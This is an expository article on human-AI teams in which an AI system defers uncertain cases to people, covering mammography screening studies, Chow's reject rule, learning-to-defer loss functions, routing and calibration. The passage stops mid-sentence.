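# Human-AI team accuracy when AI systems defer to people on uncertain cases

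## What does it mean for an AI to defer, and how is a team scored?

An AI system that defers decides the cases it is confident about and leaves the others to a person. In breast-cancer screening, for example, radiologists read hundreds of X-ray exams a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a program that closes an exam when it is confident the exam is normal and raises a warning when it is confident the exam looks suspicious. It gives no verdict on the rest, and a radiologist decides them.

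On its own, the program was less accurate than the average radiologist. On exams from two screening sites not used in its training, it caught 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the normal exams, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist. But in a simulation, the program and radiologist together caught 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 point more of the normal exams. The program也correctly decided 63% of exams without anyone looking at them. The combination did better because the program outperformed the radiologists on the exams it didn't defer.

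### Three arrangements

Researchers use "rejection", "abstention", "deferral" and "selective prediction" with little consistency. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), for example, uses "selective prediction" for the whole literature. Broadly, selective prediction means that a system shows or acts on its prediction only when it is confident enough. This covers three set-ups, which differ in who makes the final decision.

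In the strict sense of deferral, the AI decides the cases it keeps without review, and the person sees and decides only the deferred cases. The simulated screening team works this way.

Under selective advice, by contrast, the person decides every case, and the AI offers an opinion only where it is confident. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Some women's exams were read with a later version of the same program and others without it. Radiologists remained responsible for every exam. In the AI-supported group, the program tagged 59% of exams as normal and flagged 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist passed a highly suspicious exam as normal, an alert then prompted them to look again. The program left the remaining 39%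 or so unmarked.

The same software can serve either arrangement, and Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if every "normal" tag had become the final result, with no radiologist reading the exam. Automation would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found among the tagged exams in the AI-supported group. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group screened without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read every exam. The share of women called back for further tests would have been 15.0% lower than in the group without AI, compared with 2.5% lower in the real workflow. In a short trade-press item, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, Blake (2026) reports that a European certification of September 2026 permits the program's maker, the Berlin company Vara, to issue reports on normal exams without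 direct radiologist review.

The remaining arrangement, abstention, is the one most people encounter. The AI gives no answer, whether or not a particular person is waiting to take over. For example, someone asks a chatbot when a treaty came into force, and it replies "I don't know". Usually nobody is waiting to take over, so the user, who probably asked because they didn't know, may look the date up, ask a friend, guess or drop the matter. When the chatbot does answer, the user has to decide how far to trust it.

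It is important not to confuse these arrangements because they fail in different ways. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong output when one would have done better unaided. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the biases that working with AI can trigger in people. Under strict deferral, it cannot affect the cases the AI keeps, since no person sees them, and any AI error in those cases goes uncorrected. Under selective advice, or with an assistant, a person could catch the error but may instead adopt it. A result from one arrangement is therefore weak evidence about another until someone has checked what the people involved could see and overrule.

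### Confidence, coverage and calibration

Coverage is the share of cases the AI decides itself, and the deferral rate is the share it leaves to a person. At 90% coverage, one case in ten goes to the person. Designers usually set coverage by putting a threshold on the system's confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that its answer is right.

Bondi and colleagues' system, for example, looks at photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, many of them empty, and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an animal. A score near either end means a confident answer, and the system defers when the score falls inside a middle interval. To set the interval, the researchers tried a grid of possible end points and chose the pair that gave the highest team accuracy without exceeding a cap on the deferral rate. The cap accounts for volunteers' limited time,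 since without it the best interval might send them far more pictures than they could review.

All of this depends on how informative the confidence score is. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated system assigns 80% confidence to a set of cases, it gets about 80% of them right. A badly calibrated system may still rank its cases correctly from most to least reliable, which is enough for a designer who only wants to pass the least reliable tenth to a person. Comparing the system with a person also requires the confidence values themselves to be accurate. If a radiologist gets 75% of some kind of exam right, a program that reports 80% confidence is more accurate than the radiologist if it is right 80% of the time, but less accurate if it is right closer to 65% of the time.

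*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons a model may be unsure, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous if the model cannot recover the right answer from the information it has, perhaps because a healthy and a diseased patient can look the same on the available measurements. More training data of the same kind will often not help. A case is novel if it resembles nothing in the training data, as when a sensor breaks or the population changes. The distinction affects how much a person can help. Someone looking at the same ambiguous image may be as unsure as the model unless they know something it doesn't, whereas a broken sensor may be obvious to anyone.

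### Scoring the team

The score of a deferring team is a weighted average of its members' scores, each taken on that member's own cases:

team accuracy = coverage × AI accuracy on kept cases + deferral rate × human accuracy on deferred cases

Suppose 1,000 cases come in and coverage is 80%, so the AI decides 800 and defers 200 to a person. The AI gets 95% of its cases right (760) and the person gets 70% of theirs right (140), so the team's accuracy is 90%. The person's accuracy on deferred cases, here 70%, is called the fallback accuracy. It can be well below the person's usual accuracy, because the deferred cases are not a representative sample of all cases.

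Whether 90% is a good score depends on how the person and the AI would each have done alone. Suppose the person would have scored 85% on all 1,000 cases. If the AI would have got 150 of the 200 deferred cases right, it would have scored 91% alone. The team still beats the person, but deferring has lowered accuracy and taken up the person's time. If the AI would have got only 110 right, it would have scored 87% alone, and the team beats both of its members, which is called complementarity. A team should be compared with the better of its two members, because anyone choosing between the three options would want the best one. A study can make this comparison only if it records what the AI would have answered on the cases it deferred.

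An AI system's accuracy on the cases it keeps is no substitute for the team's accuracy on all cases, because it leaves out what happens to the cases the system defers. The system can also nearly always raise its accuracy on kept cases by keeping fewer of them.

In the wildlife camera study, the team had little room to improve on the AI alone. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of images and the AI on 97.2%, so the team had to exceed 97.2% to do better than either. Sending each image to whichever of the two would get it right would have raised accuracy to 99.4%. Bondi and colleagues chose a deferral rate of 1%. At that rate, the team could gain at most one percentage point over the AI alone, and only if the AI was wrong on every deferred image and the volunteers were right on all of them.

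"The person alone" also needs pinning down. Leibig and colleagues compared their team with a single radiologist. In the German programme two radiologists read each exam independently, and a conference settles any exam that either of them finds suspicious. Every cancer in the data was one that this fuller process had detected. The simulated team could therefore beat one reader, but the design gave it no way to beat the clinic, which by construction had found all the cancers there were to find. (Vara funded the study, and several of its authors worked there.)

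Accuracy can also mislead when few of the people screened have the disease. About 6.2 in every 1,000 women in Eisemann and colleagues' study turned out to have breast cancer, so a program that called every exam normal would have been right more than 99% of the time without finding any cancers. Medical studies therefore report sensitivity, the share of cancers found, and specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared. The formula still works if one applies it separately to the cancers and the healthy exams, using a different coverage figure for each.

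### From rejected characters to fallible colleagues

The idea comes from two papers by the engineer C. K. Chow, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977). In 1957 Chow was at the Burroughs Corporation, working on machines that read numerals in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. The designer assigns a penalty to every outcome, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading. The machine then takes whichever option has the lowest expected penalty.

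Chow returned to the subject at IBM in 1970 and worked out the tradeoff between errors and rejections. A stricter machine makes fewer mistakes, but it also rejects some characters it would have read correctly, so avoiding one error usually takes more than one rejection. The best policy is to reject a character when the probability of its most likely reading falls below a threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls this policy by its usual name, Chow's rule.

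Chow mentioned "rescan or manual inspection" for rejected characters, but the theory did not model either. The mathematics includes no error rate for the inspector, and each rejection carries a penalty fixed in advance, however hard the character may be for a person to read. That simplification is reasonable for smudged numerals, but not for a scan that is as hard for radiologists as it is for the machine.

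In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) describe a model that either predicts or passes the case to an outside decision-maker, who may have extra information but may also be biased or inconsistent. The penalty for passing is the decision-maker's error on that case, rather than a fixed amount. Chow's kind of rejection is the special case in which the decision-maker performs equally well on every case. Madras and colleagues called their approach learning to defer, which means training a system to choose, case by case, between its own prediction and a person's.

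In their example, a program for detecting melanoma is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. A rejecting system would hand those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the program's unreliable guess. Conversely, for illnesses the doctor knows well, the program should defer more readily than its own confidence suggests.

Madras and colleagues used no human participants in their experiments. In one experiment, on predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, they trained a second neural network as a simulated decision-maker and gave it a fact about each defendant that the model lacked. They then flipped its answers with a probability of 30% for younger defendants, to imitate an inconsistent judge. The simulated decision-maker was then less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two was more accurate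 than either alone. The model had learned to defer mainly on older defendants, for whom the simulated decision-maker was reliable.

A stand-in like this gives the same answer whether or not it is part of a team. So does a file of old human decisions, which many later studies used for the last term of the scoring formula. Bondi and colleagues point out that most earlier work assumed people behave the same way in a human-AI team as they do alone, and Pesenti and colleagues describe as common the assumption that human performance does not depend on which cases the system defers. Both groups then tested the assumption on live participants. Leibig and colleagues made it deliberately, to avoid modeling how radiologists react to the program. Their simulated radiologist accepted every warning about a suspicious exam. When Eisemann and colleagues studied the later version of the program with working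 radiologists, the radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 such warnings it showed.

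## When does handing uncertain cases to people raise accuracy?

Deferring a case is worthwhile if the person is more likely than the AI to get it right, by a large enough margin to justify asking. As the melanoma example showed, the AI's uncertainty alone is not enough to determine this.

### The rule for a single case

In the derivation of the rule, each wrong final answer counts as a loss of 1. For a given case, *a* is the AI's chance of being right, *h* is the person's, and *c* is the penalty for asking the person, measured in errors. A penalty of 0.05 means the designer would accept one extra error to spare the person 20 questions.

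If the AI keeps the case, the expected loss is 1 − *a*. If it defers, the expected loss is the person's chance of being wrong plus the cost of asking, or 1 − *h* + *c*. Deferring is better when

1 − *h* + *c* < 1 − *a*, which simplifies to *h* − *a* > *c*

If the person has time for every case the AI might send, the choice on one case doesn't affect the others. The total loss is the sum of the losses on each case, so applying the rule case by case gives the lowest total. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove this when deferring itself adds no loss. The AI then defers whenever the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right, given what the system can observe about the case. Otherwise, it gives its most probable answer.

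Chow's rule follows if every rejection has the same loss, *d*. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − *a*, where *a* is the probability that the answer is right, so the machine should reject when *a* is below 1 − *d*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and a rejection loss of 0.2. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between. With two options, the better guess is right at least half the time, so the machine would never reject if the rejection loss were above 0.5.

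When a person takes the rejected cases, *d* is the person's error rate plus the cost of asking, 1 − *h* + *c*. It is constant if the person is equally good at every case and every question costs the same. For example, if the person is right 80% of the time on every kind of case and each question costs 0.05, *d* is 0.25, so the AI should hand over each case on which its confidence is below 75%. The threshold should be higher for a more skilled person. If the person's skill varies between cases, no single threshold works, because two cases with the same AI confidence can require opposite decisions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a more general form of Chow's rule, in which the rejection cost depends on the case.

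### When reviewers' time is limited

Suppose a clinic's radiologists can take 50 deferred exams a day. If all the day's exams are available at once, the system should rank them by *h* − *a* and defer the top 50, leaving out any for which *h* − *a* is less than *c*, the cost of asking. This has the same effect as raising *c* until only 50 exams qualify.

The problem is harder when cases arrive continuously and a backlog delays every answer. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem in content moderation. In the paper's model, an AI immediately leaves each new post up or takes it down, and decides whether to queue it for human review. A reviewer can reverse the AI's decision, but any mistake keeps causing harm until then.

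If the AI's decision has an expected loss of *r* per period and the post stays relevant for *ℓ* periods, then skipping the review costs *r* × *ℓ*. Reviewing the post costs *r* for each period it waits. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post to review if

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ the number of posts of the same type already waiting

where *β* is 1 divided by the square root of the number of post types times the longest lifetime. With four types that all last 100 periods, *β* is 0.05. A type with an expected loss of 0.8 per period joins the queue if no more than four of its kind are waiting, and a type with an expected loss of 0.2 joins only if no more than one is. The queue therefore works like a cost of asking that rises as reviewers fall behind.

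A fixed threshold cannot adjust in this way. In one of their examples, an identical post arrives every period and the only reviewer finishes a review every two periods on average. The posts are identical, so a fixed threshold admits all of them or none. Admitting none leaves the reviewer idle. If every post is admitted, the queue grows until posts expire before the reviewer reaches them, and the total loss is at least two-thirds of the loss with no reviews. Ideally the reviewer would see half the posts promptly, which would cut the loss to one-half.

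Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always discover the truth, so *h* is 1. Their rule is for allocating reviewers' time, on the assumption that reviewers do better than the AI. If reviewers can make mistakes, the natural change would be to replace the loss from skipping a review with the expected reduction in loss from doing one, but their theorems do not cover that case.

### A worked example

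In the earlier example, the AI keeps 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 760 of them right. If it would also be right on 120 of the 200 uncertain cases it defers, it would score 88% alone. The table compares two people who could take the deferred cases, each of whom would score 80% alone.

| | AI | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 800 confident cases | 760 | 660 | 690 |
| Right on the 200 unsure cases | 120 | 140 | 110 |
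| Accuracy alone | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| Team accuracy if the AI defers the 200 | n/a | 90% | 87% |

With Person A, the team scores two percentage points higher than the AI alone, even though A is eight points less accurate than the AI overall. With Person B, the team gets 870 right, which is fewer than the AI gets alone. A and B are equally accurate overall, so the difference comes entirely from their fallback accuracy, which is 70% for A and 55% for B. Deferring raises the team's accuracy only if the person's fallback accuracy exceeds the 60% that the AI would score on the same 200 cases. Deferring to A yields 20 more right answers for 200 questions, so it is worthwhile only if asking a question is less than a tenth as bad as making an error.

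Whether deferral helps also depends on how well the confidence score identifies the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. If the score contained no information, the 200 deferred cases would in effect be a random sample. The AI would have got 88% of them right and Person A gets only 80%, so the team would score 86.4%, worse than the AI alone. Smaller flaws in the score matter too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which would let a designer be stricter about the classes on which a program is overconfident.

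Even an accurate confidence score describes only the AI. Suppose the 200 unsure cases consist of 100 blurred images and 100 images of a rare condition, and the AI gets 60 of each right. Person A gets 90 of the blurred images right but only 50 of the others. Deferring only the blurred images would raise team accuracy from 90% to 91%, but no confidence threshold can separate the two kinds because the AI's confidence is 60% on both. The router, the part of the system that decides who handles each case, would also need information about the person. Similarly, Person B could have a poor average but still be more accurate than the AI on some group of cases, which would then be worth deferring.

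### The perfect-router ceiling

A perfect router would give each case to the person or the AI, whichever gets it right, whenever either one does. The team would then be wrong only on cases that both get wrong. No team that has to adopt one of its members' answers can be more accurate than this. The 99.4% in the wildlife camera study was an upper limit of this kind.

The ceiling depends on how often the AI and the person are wrong on the same cases. In the table, the AI is wrong on 120 cases and Person A on 200. If they were never wrong together, the ceiling would be 100%. They could both be wrong on at most 100 cases, 40 where the AI is confident and 60 where it is unsure. The ceiling would then be 90%, and no router could improve on deferring all 200 unsure cases, which already reaches it.

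The usual measure of overlap is the error correlation, written ρ. It is zero if the AI's mistakes give no indication of where the person will go wrong, and positive if the two tend to fail on the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use it to express the share of cases that both get wrong, with *e*₁ and *e*₂ as the two error rates:

share both wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ × √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

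For error rates of 12% and 20%, the share of cases both members get wrong is 2.4% plus ρ times 13%, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The ceiling on team accuracy is 97.6% if the errors are uncorrelated, 93.7% if ρ is 0.3, and 90% if ρ is just under 0.6. Some correlation is likely even between members who work in different ways, because some cases are hard for everyone. Shared training or shared evidence adds to it. The overlap differs from task to task, so a designer has to measure it.

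Real routers fall short of the ceiling because they cannot always identify which member is right. In a yes-or-no task, when two members disagree, identifying the one who is right gives the answer. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a delegation system with a complete model of every member could make the predictions itself, so the team would be unnecessary.

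A more realistic test uses the yes-or-no cases on which the members disagree. The team beats its better member only if it gets more of these cases right than that member does. When one member is more accurate than the other, shared errors make this harder. Suppose the AI and Person A are both wrong on 30 cases. They disagree on 260 others, and the AI is right in 170 of those, or 65%. If they are instead both wrong on 100 cases, but each makes the same total number of errors as before, they disagree on only 120, and the AI is right in 100 of those, or 83%. The router then has to choose correctly in more than 83% of the disagreements to beat the AI alone.

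Guo and colleagues claim that once the correlation between team members' errors reaches a critical level, no rule for combining their answers and confidence levels can beat the better member. Their theorem assumes that the task is yes-or-no and that each member sees evidence blurred by normally distributed noise and bases its confidence on that evidence. They argue that when errors are highly correlated, the members disagree mainly on cases where both are unsure, so their confidence levels offer little help in choosing between their answers.

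The numerical threshold is much less reliable than this general idea. Guo and colleagues' formula is exact only for members whose accuracy is close to 50%, where the critical correlation roughly equals the accuracy. For two members who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives 3.2, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. The paper's plain-English explanation gives 0.8 for the same pair. Guo and colleagues also say that nearly perfect members need nearly uncorrelated errors, which contradicts a threshold that rises with accuracy. In their data on people and image classifiers, pairs below the predicted threshold gained 4.2% on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. This is evidence that correlated errors limit a team, but the formula does not give designers a dependable cutoff.

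There are also several ways around the theorem's limit. The theorem covers only rules whose inputs are the members' answers and confidence levels. Guo and colleagues count learned deferral among these rules, but a router that examines the case itself has more information and could learn, for instance, that people do better on blurred images. The theorem also doesn't cover discussion, in which a person and an AI exchange reasons and may arrive at an answer neither began with. A designer can also try to lower the correlation, for example by training the AI on different data.

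### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that it is not safe to follow whichever of the person and the AI is more confident, even when both are well calibrated. They consider yes-or-no tasks scored by the share of right answers. Each team member reports a calibrated probability, and a fixed, non-random rule turns those probabilities into a decision. The rule's designer does not know how the members' predictions are related.

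Peng and colleagues show that, under these assumptions, a rule can guarantee that the team never does worse than its *least* accurate member only if the rule always follows the same member, except where another member is completely certain.

An example modelled on their proof shows how this can happen. Of 50 patients, 44 are ill and six are healthy. A doctor cannot tell the six healthy patients from four of the ill ones, so she gives each of these ten a 40% chance of being ill. She is certain that the other 40 are ill. A program cannot tell the same six from those 40, so it gives each of these 46 an 87% chance of being ill. It is certain that the remaining four are ill. Both sets of probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

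Alone, the doctor calls the ten doubtful patients healthy and makes four mistakes. The program calls its 46 doubtful patients ill and makes six. For the six healthy patients, the program's 87% chance of illness is further from even than the doctor's 40%, so a rule that picks the more confident judgment follows the program and makes the same six mistakes. If another 50 patients are added with the roles of doctor and program reversed, each makes ten mistakes in 100, and the rule makes 12.

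The 40% and 87% are averages over different groups of patients. The six healthy patients belong to both groups, and the program's 87% is wrong for all of them. The same problem can arise when the AI defers whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, provided the person's decisions also come from calibrated probabilities. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on calibration alone, but it does not show that such situations are common or that any particular rule fails in any particular clinic.

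Designers can solve this problem if they have records of both members' judgments on the same cases, together with the right answers. In the example, a designer with these records would see that every patient with one report of 40% and one of 87% was healthy, and could get all 100 patients right. Learning to defer relies on this kind of data. Independent errors would also help, since a majority vote among independent judges who are each better than chance is more accurate than any one of them, but nobody can guarantee that a person and a program err independently.

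Without such records, the only safe arrangement under Peng and colleagues' theorem is for one member to decide every case unless the other is certain. Being 95% confident is not enough, because that figure may be far off for the cases on which the two disagree. The theorem also depends on how the team is scored. If the team reports probabilities and is scored on their squared error, averaging the members' probabilities ensures that the team does no worse than its worst member. It is an open question whether the theorem extends to tasks with more than two possible answers.

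### What the router cannot see

A router can use joint records to estimate the person's chance of being right. Nalisnick and colleagues study how detailed that estimate must be, treating the AI and the person as fixed and calibrated. Their router defers when its estimate of the person's chance exceeds the AI's confidence. Setting ties aside, they prove that it makes the fewest possible errors if and only if it can tell which cases the person is more likely than the AI to get right. It needs no finer detail, so if the AI's confidence is 60%, the router can group cases where the person's chance is 80% with cases where it is 90%. But the more specialised the person's strengths, the finer the distinctions the router must draw, and a router that could draw them all might have enough information to make the person unnecessary.

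Choosing which cases to defer is harder when the person has information that the router lacks. Yet such information is also the best reason to ask a person, because a person can beat the best possible use of the AI's data only by knowing something the data leave out. Suppose a program is right on 75% of a group of patients whose scans look alike. The doctor knows half of these patients well and is right on 95% of them, but is right on only 50% of the others. The doctor's average is 72.5%, so a router that uses only the scans will leave every case to the program, and the team will score 75%. A router that could identify the patients the doctor knew would defer that half, and the team would score 85%.

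The team can still beat its members. If the doctor were right on 65% of the unfamiliar patients, the doctor's average across the group would be 80%. The router would then defer the whole group and gain five points over the program, but still fall short of 85%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove only that hidden information can leave a gap between the best available router and an ideal one. They leave out errors from training a router on limited data, so real routers may do worse.

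One remedy is to give the router some of the missing information, such as whether the doctor has treated the patient before. Nalisnick and colleagues favour having the person judge every case and combining that judgment with the AI's probabilities, since the person's answer reflects what that person knows. This gives up deferral's main practical advantage, that people don't have to look at every case.

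Combining judgments is also a problem when both rely on the same evidence. Nalisnick and colleagues tested a standard formula that treats the two judgments as independent, using images of skin lesions and simulated people. When the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the formula worked best with the best-calibrated image classifier. When the simulated person saw the same images as the classifier, combined accuracy was highest with the worst-calibrated one. In that case the formula counted the same evidence twice, and better calibration did not correct the error.

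People who receive AI advice may double-count evidence that they and the AI share. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence even though both draw on some of the same sources. If the overlap is small, the advice still helps. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable AI makes up for the double-counting. With a large overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

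## How does a system learn which cases to hand over?

The ideal rule compares the AI's chance of being right on a case with the person's, but a real system has to estimate those chances from data. The simplest method needs only cases with known answers. Methods that account for the person also need that person's answers to the same cases, which are much harder to collect.

### A threshold on the AI's confidence

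Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start with a trained image classifier and look for a confidence threshold that holds the error rate on the cases it keeps below a chosen target. The classifier scores each possible category, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest number is the confidence. It doesn't have to be calibrated, because the method uses it only to rank cases.

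The program chooses its threshold using labelled cases left out of training. It tries a threshold, counts the errors among the cases above it, and works out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If that upper limit is below the target, the program tries a lower threshold, which keeps more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one.

Suppose the AI makes no errors on 1,000 kept cases. If its true error rate were *b*, the probability of this would be (1 − *b*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That probability equals 0.001 when *b* is about 0.7%, so the designer can claim an error rate below 0.7% with 99.9% confidence. The actual method is slightly stricter because it tries several thresholds.

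Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. With a target error rate of 1%, the system kept 78.6% of a fresh set of pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. The classifier was about 93.5% accurate overall, which implies it would have been right on roughly 73% of the pictures it deferred. Deferral helps only if people do better than that on the same pictures, which the method cannot check. Its guarantee covers only the kept cases, and only while new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

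### Comparing two predicted errors

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, also predicted the person's errors. They trained a neural network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. They also trained two smaller networks. One predicted whether doctors would disagree with each other about an image, as a stand-in for the doctors' chance of error. The other predicted whether the diagnostic network would disagree with the doctors. The diagnostic network took the images on which the doctors' predicted error most exceeded its own.

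The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the AI's about 4%. The best division of the work lowered the combined error rate to about 3.5%, even though the doctors were more reliable than the AI on only about 5% of the images. But some of this gain came from second opinions, because Raghu and colleagues reassigned the time doctors saved on the AI's images to the remaining ones, so several doctors could grade the same image. The result therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right cases to defer.

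Disagreement is also an imperfect stand-in for error, because doctors can all make the same mistake. When Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by the actual difference in error rates instead of the predicted difference, the human-AI team did considerably better. In principle, better predictions could capture some of that gain.

Another limitation is that the AI learns its task without taking the person into account. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases. An expert is perfect on the larger group, and the AI is a simple model that can separate the answers only with a single straight line. When trained on all the cases, the AI fits one line to both groups and does badly on each. The team would do better if the AI learned only the smaller group and left the larger one to the expert, but training can lead to this only if it takes the expert into account.

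### Training the predictor and the deferral choice together

Training a neural network means adjusting it in small steps to reduce a penalty called the loss. The team's number of errors works poorly as a loss because a tiny adjustment usually leaves that number unchanged, so it doesn't indicate which adjustments would help. Researchers instead minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss.

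Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as an extra category alongside the possible answers. The network gives each option a positive number *p*, and these numbers add up to 1. For each training case,

loss = −log *p*(correct answer) − [person was right] × log *p*(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the person answered that case correctly and 0 otherwise. In use, the system defers when *p*(defer) is at least as large as the number for every answer.

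Suppose the network outputs 0.5 for "ill", 0.2 for "healthy" and 0.3 for "defer" on a scan of a patient who is ill. If the doctor got this case wrong, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and the next training step raises "ill" and lowers the other two. If the doctor got it right, the second term adds 1.20 to the loss, and the training step raises "defer".

Now suppose the training data contain many scans like this one. Of these patients, 70% are ill, and the doctor is right about 80% of them. The average loss is then

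−0.7 ln *p*(ill) − 0.3 ln *p*(healthy) − 0.8 ln *p*(defer)

This is lowest when the three outputs are in the ratio 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.8. Since they must add up to 1, they are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Defer" is the largest, so the system hands over the case. This is correct because the doctor is right 80% of the time, while the AI would be right 70% of the time if it answered "ill". If the doctor were right only 60% of the time, the output for "ill" would be 0.44 and the output for "defer" 0.38, so the system would answer "ill" itself.

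The same reasoning works for any set of probabilities, which is why the loss is *consistent*. A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it perfectly, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, leads to the decisions that minimise the team's errors. No real system meets those conditions, so consistency doesn't show that a particular network will come close to those decisions.

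Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 problems like the one with two groups and trained linear models on them. The consistent loss did no better than comparing confidence. A variant that stops teaching the network the correct answer whenever the expert was right did 6.4 percentage points better on average, but it is not consistent.

### Repairs to the joint loss

The first repair concerned calibration. In the example, a designer can recover the doctor's accuracy by dividing *p*(defer) by 1 − *p*(defer), which gives 0.444 / 0.556 = 0.8. But a real network can give "defer" an output of 0.6, which would imply that the doctor has a 150% chance of being right. In a test with a simulated expert, Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that the estimate exceeded 100% for 39.4% of the pictures.

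They replaced the shared set of numbers with separate yes-or-no questions, one for each possible answer and one for whether the person will be right. The last output directly estimates the person's accuracy and always lies between 0 and 1. The average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the earlier loss even after capping its impossible values at 100%. The new loss is also consistent, and its team accuracy was similar or better. The more accurate estimates matter most to a designer who wants to subtract a penalty for asking the person, or to tell a clinician how risky a deferred case is.

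The second repair dealt with models that cannot represent every function. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) consider a linear classifier paired with a linear rule for deferring. They prove that, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, even when some pair makes no errors. Without deferral, an efficient algorithm can find a perfect linear classifier whenever one exists.

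They offer two ways to cope. One is an exact search, which is practical only for moderately sized problems. The other is a new loss:

loss = −2 log ( *p*(correct answer) + [person was right] × *p*(defer) )

Because the sum is inside the logarithm, when the person was right the network can reduce its loss by assigning more probability either to the correct answer or to deferring. Suppose it outputs 0.05 for each of two answers and 0.90 for "defer", and the doctor was right. The 2020 loss is 3.1, mostly because the network gave the correct answer a low probability, even though the system will defer on this case. The new loss is only 0.1, so training can focus on other cases.

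If the available models allow a team that makes no errors, minimising this loss finds one. This property is called realizable consistency. Finding the minimum may still be hard, and the hardness result implies that it sometimes must be. Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether the loss was also consistent in the original sense. The search for losses with both properties was the subject of *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024).

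The table gives team accuracy for some of the tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used to compare the methods. The first row uses artificial data for which a perfect linear team exists, and the other rows use recorded human answers.

| Task | Threshold | Compare errors | 2020 loss | One-vs-all | Realizable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 88.2% | 91.8% | 89.1% | 91.8% | 97.9% |
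| Reoffending | 67.8% | 67.7% | 66.8% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| Small photographs | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Hate speech | 92.6% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 91.9% | 92.4% |
| Very noisy photographs | 75.6% | 74.3% | 70.7% | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| Collapsed lung on X-ray | 97.2% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Cloudy lung on X-ray | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.3% |

The large advantage on artificial data mostly disappears on real data. Across the nine tasks with human answers, the plain threshold beat all three joint losses on four and came within 1.4 percentage points of the best of them on the other five. Mozannar and colleagues advise trying the comparison of predicted errors first, but the threshold beat that method on six of the nine tasks. Most of these gaps are small, and the ranking might change with other data. Still, a designer with little human data can start with a threshold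 and lose little accuracy, provided the people are good enough at the cases it defers. Pesenti and colleagues found a bias toward deferring rare classes whether the system used a threshold, a comparison of predicted errors or the realizable loss.

### Costs and several experts

Another problem is underfitting, in which the network fails to learn patterns in its training data. With one expert, this happens when the system is penalized for asking. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss weights each option by the highest penalty on that case minus the option's own penalty. Suppose asking adds a penalty of 0.05 and the expert is wrong. Deferring then has a penalty of 1.05, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and the right answer has none. The right answer therefore gets a weight of 1.05, and each wrong answer gets 0.05. In a task with 1,000 categories, the wrong answers have a combined weight of about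 50, which makes it hard for the network to learn the right one.

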